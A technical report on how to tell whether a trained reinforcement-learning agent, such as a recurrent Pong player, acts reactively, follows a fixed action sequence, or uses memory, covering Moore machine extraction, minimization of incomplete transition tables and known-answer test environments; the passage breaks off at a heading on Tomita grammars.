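# Reactive, open-loop and memory-using policies in reinforcement learning: how to tell which one an agent has learned

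## What an agent's action can depend on

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The rule the trained agent uses to choose its actions is its policy. Two policies can earn the same reward and still differ in what their actions depend on. One may respond only to the agent's current input, while another combines that input with earlier ones. A policy can also earn a high reward by producing a fixed series of actions, whatever the input. When the policy is a neural network, its rule is spread over many thousands of numerical weights, so nobody can tell which kind it is by reading them.

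The Atari game Pong illustrates the problem. The player moves a paddle on the right of the screen against a computer-controlled paddle on the left, and each side tries to get the ball past the other (*JAXtari*, 2026). Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained a network with a built-in memory until it scored 21, a perfect score. A network could reach 21 by reacting to the ball's position on the screen, by remembering earlier positions and working out where the ball is going, or by following a fixed series of paddle movements that happens to beat this particular opponent. Koul and colleagues concluded that their network reacted to the screen and made no real use of its memory. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained Pong networks in much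 the same way and found that they could remove every response to the screen without lowering the score.

### Observations, states and rewards

An agent and its environment interact in time steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a numerical reward and the next observation. In Pong, the observation is a picture of the screen, the actions move the paddle or keep it still, and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its score is the sum of its rewards.

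The state of the environment is everything that determines what can happen next. According to Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, the state of an Atari game is the 128 bytes of the console's working memory. Agents normally observe only the picture that the console draws from those bytes. An environment is fully observable if the current observation contains everything relevant to the best action, and partially observable otherwise. In a partially observable environment, the best action may depend on the whole history of observations and actions, or at least on a summary that keeps everything relevant from that history (*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, 2026).

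A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Two moments can produce identical frames even though the ball is heading up towards the agent's side in one and down in the other. The paddle should move differently in each case, but a policy that receives one frame and keeps no record of earlier ones has to treat them alike.

The first of two usual remedies is frame stacking, which gives the agent the last few frames, typically four, as input at each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that several frames together give the ball's approximate velocity as well as its position, whereas one frame gives only its position. Hausknecht and Stone report that researchers could not identify any of 49 commonly used Atari games that remained partially observable with four frames as input. But a stack holds only a fixed number of recent frames, so it doesn't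 help when the agent needs to remember something that happened a minute ago.

Whether a policy counts as using memory depends on what the agent receives at one step. A network that receives four stacked frames at once can respond to the ball's motion without memory, because the motion is part of the observation. Koul and colleagues gave their agents a single grey frame, 80 pixels square, at each step, so any information about motion had to come through the second remedy.

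### Recurrent policies

The second remedy is a network that carries something forward from each step to the next. What it carries is a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, and a network built this way is a recurrent policy. Two operations describe it:

$$h_t = \delta(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t)$$

The function $\delta$ computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current observation, and $\pi$ computes the action from the new hidden state. In the Atari networks of Koul and colleagues, the hidden state consisted of 32 numbers. Some designs also use the previous action as an input, as in the general form in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025). "Memory" here always means this hidden state, not the store of past games that many methods draw on during training.

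The literature uses time indices inconsistently. Koul and colleagues, and later Danesh and colleagues, write the update as $h_{t+1} = \delta(f_t, h_t)$, where $f_t$ denotes the features that the network extracts from $o_t$, and pair it with $a_t = \pi(h_t)$. Taken literally, this means that the current observation cannot affect the action until the next step, so a purely reactive policy would always be one step late. But Koul and colleagues list the data from which they build their machines in the order old state, current observation, new state, and the action that follows the transition, which matches the two equations given earlier.

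In those equations, the action depends on $h_t$ alone, so even the current observation can affect the action only through the hidden state. The hidden state will therefore change from frame to frame even in a policy that retains nothing from the past, and this change is not evidence of memory.

Recurrent networks can use their memory when a game requires it, though a given trained network may not. Hausknecht and Stone made a version of Pong in which each frame had a 50% chance of being blank. Their recurrent network received one frame at a time and still played well, and individual units responded to events that no single frame can show, such as the ball bouncing off a wall. On nine ordinary Atari games, where four stacked frames are enough, the recurrent network did about as well on average as a network with stacked frames and no recurrence.

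### The Moore machine

Thirty-two continuous numbers are hard to reason about, so much of the work on this question replaces them with something finite. A Moore machine has a finite set of states, including a starting state. Each state has a label, which here is an action. A table gives the next state for every pair of current state and observation, and the observations also come from a finite set. The equations stay the same, but $h_t$ now takes one of a few values and $\delta$ is a small table.

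Here is a machine for a simplified version of the flickering game. It has three states, Stay, Up and Down, each labelled with the action of the same name, and it starts in Stay. At each step it receives one of three observations: the ball is above the paddle, the ball is below the paddle, or the screen is blank.

| Old state | Ball above | Ball below | Blank screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Up | Down | Stay |
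| Up | Up | Down | Up |
| Down | Up | Down | Down |

Suppose the observations are, in order, above, blank, blank, below and blank. The machine's states are then Up, Up, Up, Down and Down, and its actions are the same. The first two blank screens led to Up and the third to Down. Only the previous state can explain the difference, which records where the ball was last seen.

If the screen never went blank, the table would not need its last column. The machine would still have three states and move between them, but its next state would no longer depend on its current one, because "above" would lead to Up and "below" to Down from every state. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how much memory a machine uses, since three states may only represent three actions.

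### Three kinds of policy

A reactive policy chooses each action using only the current observation. For example, a night light that comes on whenever the room is dark is reactive because its response doesn't depend on how long the room has been dark.

In an open-loop policy, sometimes called a blind policy, actions depend only on the time step. A garden sprinkler on a timer is open-loop because it waters the lawn at six every morning, even when it is raining.

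A memory-using policy depends on earlier observations as well as the current one. For example, a cook who remembers salting the soup does not salt it again, even though salted and unsalted soup look the same. The cook also responds to what is visible now, and will turn down the heat if the pot boils over.

The term "memory" can be confusing because an open-loop policy usually needs a hidden state too. The network has to keep some count of its steps to perform the fortieth action in a sequence. Koul and colleagues describe such policies as relying on memory and ignoring observations, which is correct if "memory" covers any use of the hidden state. In this report, a policy that only counts steps is not memory-using, because nothing the agent has observed affects its actions.

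### The Atari games and their determinism

Most of the evidence about trained networks comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a research platform introduced in 2013 that runs dozens of Atari 2600 games in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes how agents typically interact with it. An episode begins when the emulator resets to its initial configuration and usually ends when the game is over. Most agents use frame skipping, which means the emulator repeats each action the agent chooses for a few frames, commonly four. The console runs at 60 frames a second, so an agent that skips frames this way makes about fifteen decisions a second. Many agents also merge pairs of successive frames, because the console drew some objects only on every other frame and the slow fade of 1970s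 television screens hid the gaps.

The original Atari console had no source of randomness, and neither does the emulator in its basic form. The environment is therefore deterministic, meaning that each game starts in the same state and the same sequence of actions always produces the same outcome. Koul et al. and Danesh et al. both ran their Atari experiments in this setting, with a frame skip of four.

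Determinism makes the Pong question hard. In a deterministic game, a trained network with fixed weights that always picks its highest-rated action plays the same episode every time. The frame at step 500 is always the same, and so is the action that follows it. A network that responds to that frame and a network that has counted to 500 will therefore behave identically, and a thousand recorded games provide no more information than one. However the network works, the list of actions it took is an open-loop policy with exactly the same score. As Danesh and colleagues point out, the existence of that list does not imply that the network learned anything like it.

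Even in games that require memory, an agent's score may not show how much its memory contributes. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built ten Atari-like games, each with a fully observable version and a version with part of the information hidden. Two memory designs earned nearly the same average return on the versions with hidden information, 0.469 and 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the first design's return fell by 0.090 less than the second's from the full version to the hidden one. The first was apparently better at recovering the missing information, but it played worse when everything was visible.

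### Why the difference matters

An agent that replays a sequence of actions does well only if its environment behaves the same way each time. Machado and colleagues tested an extreme case, an algorithm called the Brute that records every path it has tried and follows the best one found so far. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for a standard neural-network agent. When the emulator sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, the Brute fell to 308 and the network only to 3,123. Few tasks outside an emulator allow a long series of actions to be repeated exactly.

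Failure in a changed world does not prove that an agent was replaying a sequence. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained with this kind of random repetition, which ought to discourage memorized sequences, and tested them on simplified versions of their own games. Every type of agent scored lower over the full set of variations. In Pong the reason is fairly well understood. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the agents come to rely on the paddle's height as a guide to the ball's. Freezing the opponent while the ball approaches the agent should make the game easier, but the agents do worse. They are responding to the screen, but they rely on the opponent's paddle when they should rely on the ball.

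To find which parts of the picture affect a network's choice, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the current frame at a time and measured how much the network's preferences among actions changed. Plotted over the frame, these measurements form a saliency map, which people commonly read as showing what the agent "attends to". Their recurrent Pong agent beat the built-in opponent in over 95% of games. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the area around the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism.

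They may well be right, but the map alone is not enough to show it. The method blurs only the current frame and leaves every earlier frame intact. A network that had already stored the ball's position and direction in its hidden state would also be insensitive to a blur over the ball, at least for a few steps, but it would be using memory rather than acting blind. Maps can also mislead in the other direction. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the map for a strong Pong agent marks the ball and both paddles, but the agent cannot return the ball once the opponent's paddle is hidden.

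An agent can also respond to something it doesn't need. Danesh and colleagues give the example of a driver who has two equally good routes to a shop and picks one according to whether the temperature is an even or an odd number. Any test for dependence will detect that the driver's behaviour depends on the thermometer, but the driver doesn't need it, since always taking the same route would work just as well. Danesh and colleagues suspect that people who read saliency maps of Atari agents often mistake this kind of unnecessary dependence for strategy.

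An agent can also depend on memory it doesn't need. Wang and colleagues measured how much earlier frames affected their networks' estimates of future reward in the fully observable games, where the effect should have been close to zero because the current frame contains everything relevant. Frames from the first two thirds of an episode had a substantial effect in every game and with every memory design they tried. This dependence was harmful because noise added to a single past frame could persist in the hidden state and change the agent's choices long afterwards.

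## The two questions that separate the kinds

Once a policy is in the form of a Moore machine, its transition table, with a row for each old state and a column for each observation, shows what its actions depend on. Two questions sort the policies:

1. From a given state, do different observations ever lead to different next states? The answer is yes if any row contains two different entries.
2. For a given observation, do different previous states ever lead to different next states? The answer is yes if any column contains two different entries.

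Some row contains different entries if $\delta(h, o) \neq \delta(h, o')$ for some state $h$ and observations $o$ and $o'$. Some column contains different entries if $\delta(h, o) \neq \delta(h', o)$ for some observation $o$ and states $h$ and $h'$.

Koul and colleagues identified a policy as blind if its machine's transition table had only one column, and as memoryless if, within each column, every old state led to the same next state. Danesh and colleagues call a state a decision point if different observations lead from it to different next states, so the first question is whether the machine has any decision points.

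### The four outcomes

Suppose an agent sees a green or a red light at each step and goes left or right. Its machine has a state L, in which the agent goes left, and a state R, in which it goes right.

If the answer to both questions is no, every cell is the same and the agent repeats one action forever:

| Old state | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | L |
| R | L | L |

If only the observation matters, the policy is reactive. Here green leads to L and red to R, whatever the old state was:

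| Old state | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | R |
| R | L | R |

If only the previous state matters, the policy is open-loop. This agent alternates between left and right, and the light makes no difference:

| Old state | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| L | R | R |
| R | L | L |

If both matter, the policy is memory-using. In the next table a green light leaves the machine in its current state and a red light switches it to the other one. The agent's direction therefore depends on whether it has seen an even or an odd number of red lights since the start:

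| Old state | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | R |
| R | R | L |

The reactive machine also changes state whenever the light changes colour, so different entries in a row show that a machine isn't blind, but not that it has memory. Only differences within a column distinguish a memory-using table from a reactive one.

The two questions misclassify policies that combine a clock with the current observation. For example, an agent might go left on green and right on red at odd-numbered steps, and do the opposite at even-numbered steps. It needs its previous state to keep track of odd and even, so the answer to both questions is yes. But the lights it saw earlier don't affect what it does now, so it is not memory-using by this report's definitions. Telling it apart from a memory-using policy requires comparing whole histories.

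### States that behave alike

Tables from trained networks are rarely as tidy as these. The following machine, which starts in L1, has two states with the action left:

| Old state | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | L1 | R |
| L2 | L2 | R |
| R | L2 | R |

The answer to question two is no, even though the green column contains both L1 and L2, because the agent goes left on every green light and right on every red one. The machine is in L2 only if it has seen a red light at some point, but this difference between L1 and L2 never affects the agent's actions.

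Two states behave alike if they have the same action and every series of future observations produces the same actions from both. One series that produces different actions proves that they differ. Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016), in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, call the shortest such series the minimum distinguishing suffix and show that, for a machine with $n$ states, it is enough to try series of length up to $n^2$.

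Minimization merges states that behave alike. If every cell of the table has an entry, it can start by grouping states that have the same action. It then splits a group whenever some observation sends two of its members to different groups, and repeats this until no group splits. In the example, the initial groups are {L1, L2} and {R}. A green observation leads from either L1 or L2 to a state in {L1, L2}, and a red one leads from either to R. The first group therefore doesn't split, and merging L1 and L2 gives the reactive table.

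The two questions give reliable answers only after this step. Without it, "different next states" must be read as "next states that behave differently", and states that the machine can never reach from its start must be removed. For example, a table in which L always leads to L and R always leads to R has different entries in its columns, but an agent that starts in L never reaches R and always goes left.

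Koul and colleagues also merged observations whose columns were identical. All the columns of a minimized blind machine are identical, so the merge leaves only one. They could therefore recognize a blind machine by its single observation symbol.

Surplus states occur in trained networks. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network to report whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or an odd number of ones. This is the same computation as the red-light policy, and it needs only two states. Early in training the network had a separate state for each string, and many of these later merged. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible future output. But states that agree do not always merge. Their theory of the merging predicts that states reached by short strings may stay separate even when those reached by longer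 strings have merged, so a network can solve the problem perfectly and still have more than two states.

### The least memory a policy needs

Minimization removes states from a particular machine. A more general definition of how much memory a policy needs starts from the policy's behaviour and leaves the machine out. Call everything the agent has observed so far its history. Two histories $u$ and $v$ belong to the same class if the agent can afford to forget which of them happened:

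$$u \sim v \iff \text{every continuation } w \text{ brings the same actions after } u \text{ as after } v$$

Two histories belong to the same class if the policy takes the same actions during any series of one or more further observations that could follow both. The number of classes is the smallest number of internal states an agent needs to carry out the policy. An agent with fewer states would be in the same state after two histories that call for different behaviour, so it would act wrongly after one of them.

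| Policy | What the agent must carry forward | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | Nothing | 1 |
| Left on green, right on red | Nothing | 1 |
| Alternate left and right | Whether the number of steps is even or odd | 2 |
| Switch direction on red | Whether the number of red lights is even or odd | 2 |
| Follow the ball in Pong with blank screens | Whether the ball last appeared above, below or not yet | 3 |

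Unlike the number of states, the number of classes doesn't grow with the number of actions. A reactive machine has only one class, however many actions it can take. In a minimized machine, the answer to question two is yes exactly when there is more than one class.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the theorem behind this idea in 1957, for machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. A finite machine exists only if the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. Some simple policies fail this condition. For example, an agent that counts red lights until the first green one and then goes right that many times needs a separate class for each count.

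The number of classes reflects everything the agent carries forward, including a count of its own steps. A blind policy that performs a thousand actions with no repeating pattern needs about a thousand classes, far more than the agent that plays Pong with blank screens. Comparing histories of the same length shows whether earlier observations matter. If two of them belong to different classes, the agent must be remembering something it observed, since the step count is the same in both. For the agent that reverses its rule at even-numbered steps, the class depends only on the length of the history, so this agent combines a clock with a reaction to the current observation.

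### One run that fits every kind

This assumes a complete table. Researchers who extract a machine from a network usually fill in its table from recorded runs, which may leave most of it empty.

Suppose an agent in a deterministic environment passes a bench, a tree, a gate and a well, and goes left, right, left and right. Its machine starts in state D and moves through A, B and C back to D. The action is left in A and C, and right in B and D. This is everything the run reveals about the table:

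| Old state | Bench | Tree | Gate | Well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | A | ? | ? | ? |
| A | ? | B | ? | ? |
| B | ? | ? | C | ? |
| C | ? | ? | ? | D |

Only four of the 16 cells have an entry. The other 12 are unrecorded transitions, meaning that the pair of state and observation never occurred and the next state is unknown. No row or column contains two different entries. The agent alternates between actions, but answering no to both questions on this basis would imply that it repeats a single one.

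One way to complete the table is to copy each entry up and down its column, so that the bench always leads to A, the tree to B, the gate to C and the well to D. A then behaves like C and B like D, and merging them gives a reactive machine:

| Old state | Bench or gate | Tree or well |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | R |
| R | L | R |

Copying each entry along its row works just as well. D then always leads to A, A to B, B to C and C to D. The same states merge, and the result is a blind machine that alternates:

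| Old state | Any observation |
|---|---|
| L | R |
| R | L |

Both machines reproduce the run exactly. Both have two states, the fewest a Moore machine needs to perform two different actions, so preferring the machine with the fewest states doesn't distinguish them.

Merging A with C and B with D before filling anything in gives more candidates. The merged table has two states and four observations, with entries in four of its eight cells. Each of the other four cells can contain L or R, which makes 16 possible machines. One is reactive, one is blind, and in the other 14 the next state depends on both the previous state and the observation.

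Larger machines also fit the recorded run. The simplest learning method that Giantamidis and Tripakis describe fills gaps in the table by leaving the machine in its current state. With that rule, the agent keeps going left after the bench until it sees a tree, then keeps going right until it sees a gate, and so on. All four states now behave differently, and the machine is memory-using. It matches the recorded run perfectly, although Giantamidis and Tripakis warn that machines they complete this way generally predict new runs poorly.

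### What a blank cell means

Koul and colleagues, and later Danesh and colleagues, minimized their machines with an algorithm that Marvin Paull and Stephen Unger published in 1959 for switching circuits with incomplete specifications. A circuit designer leaves a cell blank because the outcome there doesn't matter. The minimizer may then choose whatever makes the circuit smallest, and the designer is happy with any choice. *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines* (2021) gives the formal version: a complete machine is an acceptable substitute for an incomplete one if their outputs agree on every input sequence for which the incomplete one has entries. (A Mealy machine is a close relative of the Moore machine, with its outputs attached to transitions instead of states.)

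In a table from a trained network, by contrast, a blank means that the network would do something definite if that state and observation occurred together, but nobody has seen what. Research on inferring state machines from examples treats blanks the same way. In *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021), an undefined transition represents a lack of knowledge, which further queries can reduce. A minimizer built for circuits would treat the unknown entries in a network's table as ones that don't matter, and fill in behaviour that nobody has observed.

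The minimizer can sometimes choose between different merges. *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues, 2022) explains that two states of an incomplete machine can merge if they could agree on their outputs for every input, and that this relation isn't transitive. Suppose a tree sends state P to a left-going state and state Q to a right-going one, and no run has recorded what a tree does in state S. Then S may be able to merge with either P or Q, though P and Q can't merge with each other. The minimizer's choice determines how the machine will respond to a tree in S. The paper gives an example with more than one valid grouping. Blanks also make the smallest machine much harder to find. Fast algorithms exist for complete tables, but the problem is NP-complete for incomplete ones, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Current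 tools still form groups in the same way. The minimizer in *SemML 2.0* (2026), a program that builds controllers from logical specifications, looks for sets of states that could produce the same output and move to the same group.

When a table has blanks, minimizing it yields a machine whose agreement with the original covers only the recorded runs, so Koul and colleagues claim too much for such tables when they describe their minimized machine as equivalent to the original. Giantamidis and Tripakis reserve "minimal" for the smallest machine that behaves like the original on every input, and use "smallest" for the one with the fewest states among all those that fit the data. In their terms, minimizing an incomplete table yields a "smallest" machine.

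A transition table can easily have more blank cells than filled ones. One of Danesh and colleagues' machines for the game Boxing had 1,274 states and 1,270 observations, so its table had about 1.6 million cells. At fifteen decisions a second, filling them all would take thirty hours of play, even if no combination of state and observation came up twice. None of the 1,274 states was a decision point before minimization, but all 19 states that remained afterward were, so merging had created every one of those apparent responses to the screen.

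Danesh and colleagues avoid this problem by working mainly with the machine before minimization, and they count a policy as open-loop if that machine has no decision points. But the table for the bench and the tree has no decision points either, and a reactive policy could have produced it. If only one observation has occurred in each state, nobody has tested whether a different one would change anything.

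### When every run is the same

Playing more games doesn't fill the table if every game is identical, as in deterministic Pong. The observations in that repeated run are $o_1, \dots, o_T$, and the actions are $a_1, \dots, a_T$.

Suppose first that a reactive policy $g$ produced the run, so that $a_t = g(o_t)$. The open-loop policy

$$f(t) = g(o_t)$$

performs the same actions, because the observation at each step is fixed in advance. Now suppose that an open-loop policy $f$ produced the run. If no observation occurs twice, each one identifies its own time step. Write $\tau(o)$ for the step at which $o$ occurs. The reactive policy

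$$g(o) = f(\tau(o))$$

again performs the same actions. A memory-using policy that produced the run would have one counterpart of each kind. Since time and observation determine each other, the recorded behaviour fits a reactive, an open-loop and a memory-using policy equally well.

An agent that goes left at the bench the first time and right the second time can't be purely reactive. It could still be open-loop, because each time step brings the same observation whenever the run is repeated, so a fixed sequence of actions would produce the same behavior. Repeating a single run can therefore rule out a reactive policy if an observation recurs, but it can never rule out an open-loop one.

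Recording the hidden state doesn't change this. When runs are deterministic, the hidden state at a given step is also the same in every run, so the record still contains only one transition per time step. Access to the network helps only if someone tests it on combinations of hidden state and observation that the runs never produced.

Variation between runs makes other comparisons possible. For a policy that doesn't choose actions at random, these are the patterns that would count:

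| Pattern in the records | What it rules out | Can one repeated run contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same observation, different actions | A reactive policy | Yes, if an observation recurs |
| Same time step, different actions | An open-loop policy | No |
| Same time step and same observation, different actions | Any policy that uses only the time and the current observation | No |

Only the last of these patterns proves that the agent remembers something it observed. Testing for it requires two runs that differ early on and then reach the same observation at the same time step.

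Ruling out kinds of policy is easier than identifying the whole machine. Giantamidis and Tripakis define a characteristic sample as a set of runs that contain enough information to reconstruct a Moore machine from its inputs and outputs alone. The sample has to cover every transition, including the transition from the starting state for each possible first observation. Repeating one run gives only one first observation, so it can't produce a characteristic sample for any machine that distinguishes two or more observations.

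Covering every transition is still not enough to identify the machine for someone who sees only the actions. In one example, five short runs covered all eight transitions of a four-state machine, but the learning algorithm still produced the wrong machine. Two of the states had the same output, and no run continued long enough to show that they behaved differently later. Extending four of the runs by one input corrected the error. Researchers who can read the states directly from a network don't have this problem, because they know which state the machine is in at each step, but they still need runs that cover every transition.

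### Three claims about the same agent

A statement such as "this agent doesn't use memory" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The most specific question is what the network computes, including the next state for every combination of state and observation, even those that never occurred. In the example, this includes what the agent would do if the gate came straight after the bench. The reactive machine would go left there, and the alternating one would go right. The answer is definite for any particular network, but the recorded run doesn't contain it.

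A weaker claim is about what the recorded behaviour requires, and it covers every machine that fits the record, including the network. The run past the bench and the tree doesn't require memory, because a reactive machine reproduces it, or observations, because a blind machine does too. It does require one or the other, since an agent with neither could only repeat one action. "This behaviour needs no memory" and "this behaviour needs no observations" are therefore both true of the same agent. They contradict each other only if someone reads them as descriptions of what the network itself uses.

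The network van Rossem and Saxe trained shows how much these two claims can differ. It first fitted its training strings, which had at most ten symbols, with a branching tree of separate states. These states then merged into a finite machine that gave correct answers for strings thousands of times longer. The network's answers on the short strings alone would not show whether it was using the tree or the finite machine.

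The broadest claim is about what the task requires. To judge it, we count any policy that earns at least the same score, even if it acts quite differently. If going left four times would have earned the same reward, the task requires neither observations nor memory. In a deterministic environment, a fixed list of actions can match any score, so no such task requires an agent to observe anything.

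In a deterministic game these claims are nested, because the network is one of the machines that fit the record, and every machine that fits the record earns the same score. The task therefore requires no more memory than the record does, and the record requires no more than the network's policy does. Each requirement sets a minimum on the network's memory, but no maximum. If every policy that scores well must remember a signal from the start of the episode, then a network that scores well remembers it. But a network that wins at Pong may remember a great deal, even though a fixed list of paddle movements would win the same game.

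## Turning a network into a finite machine, and checking it on known cases

A trained recurrent network has no transition table to inspect. Its hidden state is a list of continuous numbers that may never take exactly the same values twice, so building a table first requires deciding which hidden states to treat as the same, and which observations. Koul and colleagues train two small networks on recordings of the policy to do this grouping, then insert them into the policy. They also tried training networks with discrete memory from the start, but could not get a good Atari player that way.

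### From hidden states to codes

Koul and colleagues start by running a trained policy in its environment and recording the observation, the features the network extracts from it, and the hidden state at every step. In some of the Atari play, the policy acted normally for a random number of steps and then took a random action 30% of the time, so that the recordings covered more varied situations.

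They then train two quantized bottleneck networks, one on the recorded features and one on the recorded hidden states. Each is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. An encoder $E$ turns the input $x$ into a few numbers, a rounding step turns each number into −1, 0 or 1, and a decoder $D$ reconstructs the input from the result:

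$$b(x) = D(\text{quantize}(E(x)))$$

The string of rounded values is the input's code, and hidden states with the same code become one state of the finite machine. A middle layer of four units allows $3^4 = 81$ codes, and a layer of eight allows $3^8 = 6{,}561$.

The numbers must lie between −1 and 1 before rounding. The usual function for this is tanh, but tanh is steepest at zero, so small changes in a unit's input move its output away from zero and the unit rarely settles there during training. Koul and colleagues use a different function, which they credit to Silviu Pitis:

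$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

At zero, the first term rises with a slope of 1.5 and the second falls with the same slope. They cancel, which leaves the curve flat. Writing $t = \tanh(x)$ makes the shape easier to see:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{4t^3}{1 + 3t^2}$$

The function $\phi$ grows like $4x^3$ near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. At $x = 0.5$, tanh gives 0.46 and $\phi$ gives 0.24. If each output is rounded to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1, every input within about 0.79 of zero becomes 0, compared with about 0.55 for tanh.

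Rounding also prevents the encoder from being trained in the usual way. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the error would change if a weight moved slightly. A slight movement almost never changes a rounded number, so the gradient is zero and the encoder would learn nothing. Koul and colleagues avoid this problem with a straight-through estimator. The network still rounds when it computes its output, but the gradient calculation treats the rounding step as having a slope of 1.

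### From codes to a table

Next, Koul and colleagues insert both bottlenecks into the policy, one between the layers that extract features and the recurrent layer, and the other on the loop that carries the hidden state from one step to the next. If both reproduced their inputs perfectly, the policy would behave exactly as before, but its memory would pass through a layer that has only a finite number of possible codes.

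In practice the reconstructions contain errors. If these lower the score, Koul and colleagues fine-tune the combined network on recordings of the original policy. They train it to match the probability the original gave to every action, not just the action it chose. For example, if the original gave left 55% and right 45%, the combined network should give similar probabilities. They found this much more stable than training on the chosen actions alone.

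After each round of training, their program inserts the hidden-state bottleneck, runs the whole policy in its environment, and keeps the version that scored best, according to *Moore Machine Networks (MMN)*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the instructions that accompany the code.

Koul and colleagues then run the quantized network and, at each step, record the action and the codes for the old state, the observation and the new state. If $p$ different state codes and $q$ different observation codes occur, the transition table has $p$ rows and $q$ columns. Combinations that never occur remain blank. Koul and colleagues mention erratic play only for training the bottlenecks, not for filling this table.

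The bottlenecks usually produce more codes than the policy needs, so the last step is minimization. Paull and Unger's procedure can handle blank cells because it works with pairs of states. It first rules out merging any two states with different actions. It then rules out any pair that some observation sends to a pair already ruled out, and repeats this until nothing changes. An observation can't rule out a pair if its cell is blank for either state. Finally, the procedure chooses groups of states that can all merge with one another, so that each observation leads from all the members of a group into a single group.

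Koul and colleagues merge states before they merge observations with identical columns, because merging the states in two different columns can make those columns identical.

The resulting machine is two steps removed from the network Koul and colleagues originally trained, because the bottlenecks and fine-tuning changed the network and minimization may have filled in blanks. They compare the versions by score, but similar scores don't show that the versions behave alike. The machine before minimization does describe a network that can play the game, which they consider an advantage over earlier methods that fit a separate automaton to imitate the network.

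### Mode Counter environments

To test the method, Koul and colleagues built environments for which they already knew the right machine. In a Mode Counter environment, one of four hidden modes is active at each step. The agent has four actions, one for each mode, and must choose the one that matches the active mode. It can't see the mode, but it receives a number between 0 and 1, which is informative at some steps and random noise at others.

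Three settings define each environment:

- The life span $\Delta(m)$ is the number of steps for which mode $m$ lasts.
- The transition distribution gives the probability of each mode coming next when a life span ends.
- The count set $C$ lists the steps within a mode at which the observation is informative.

The environment counts the steps since the current mode began, starting from zero. If the count is in $C$, the observation comes from the mode's own quarter of the range from 0 to 1, so mode 1 gives a number between 0 and 0.25, mode 2 a number between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on. Otherwise, the observation can be anywhere in the full range, whatever the mode.

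In the first environment, Amnesia, every mode lasts one step and the next mode is random. The count is always zero and $C = \{0\}$, so every observation reveals the current mode and the best policy is reactive.

In Blind, $C$ is empty, so no observation is informative. The modes follow a fixed sequence, and some last longer than one step. The agent can do well only by learning the sequence and tracking its position in it, so the best policy is open-loop.

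Tracker is like Amnesia except that modes can last longer. Only the first observation of each mode is informative. The best policy is memory-using, because the agent has to remember which mode it saw, count the steps until the mode ends while ignoring the noise, and then look again.

Here is the machine for a smaller version of Tracker. Mode A lasts one step and mode B lasts two. At the first step of a mode, a low number means A and a high number means B:

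| Old state | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B1 |
| B1 | B2 | B2 |
| B2 | A | B1 |

If the agent observes high, low and low, the machine goes to B1, then B2, then A. The first low number is noise because mode B is still active, and the second shows that mode A has begun. The row for B1 contains the same entry twice because the observation there doesn't matter. The machine needs one state for each step of each mode's life span, so it needs three here. It would need ten in the full environment if the four life spans added up to ten.

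Because they knew the best policies, Koul and colleagues trained a network for each environment by having it imitate the correct actions. Each network had eight hidden units and appeared to play perfectly. They then extracted machines with four or eight units in each bottleneck, which gave four combinations per environment:

| Environment | States before minimization | States after | Observations before | Observations after |
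|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 6–7 | 4 | 5–7 | 4 |
| Blind | 12–15 | 10 | 6–8 | 1 |
| Tracker | 23–91 | 10 (50 in one case) | 5 | 4 |

The minimized machine was correct in 11 of the 12 cases. In the Amnesia machine, each observation led to the same next state regardless of the current state. The Blind machine had only one observation symbol, so the agent's observations could not affect its actions. Before minimization, the bottlenecks had distinguished six to eight kinds of observation in Blind, which shows that a network can encode differences between observations that don't affect its actions.

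One of the paper's numbers for Blind must be a misprint. With eight units for the hidden state and four for the observations, the paper lists 5 states before minimization and 10 afterwards, but minimization merges states, so it can't increase their number. Ecosyste.ms lists 15 instead of 5, which fits the other results.

The exception was Tracker with four units in each bottleneck. This network scored 98% even after fine-tuning, and its machine shrank only from 58 states to 50. The network played perfectly with either bottleneck alone, so Koul and colleagues attribute the failure to the combined errors of the two. The 98% is presumably a share of correct actions. They describe a reward that depends on getting every step of an episode right, but some of their averages over 50 episodes are 99%, which an all-or-nothing reward can't produce.

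So a two-point loss in score came with a machine five times too large. Minimization preserves mistakes as well as correct behaviour. If two states should be the same but one occasionally leads to a wrong action, the procedure does not merge them, and it also keeps separate any states that lead to them.

### The Tomita grammars

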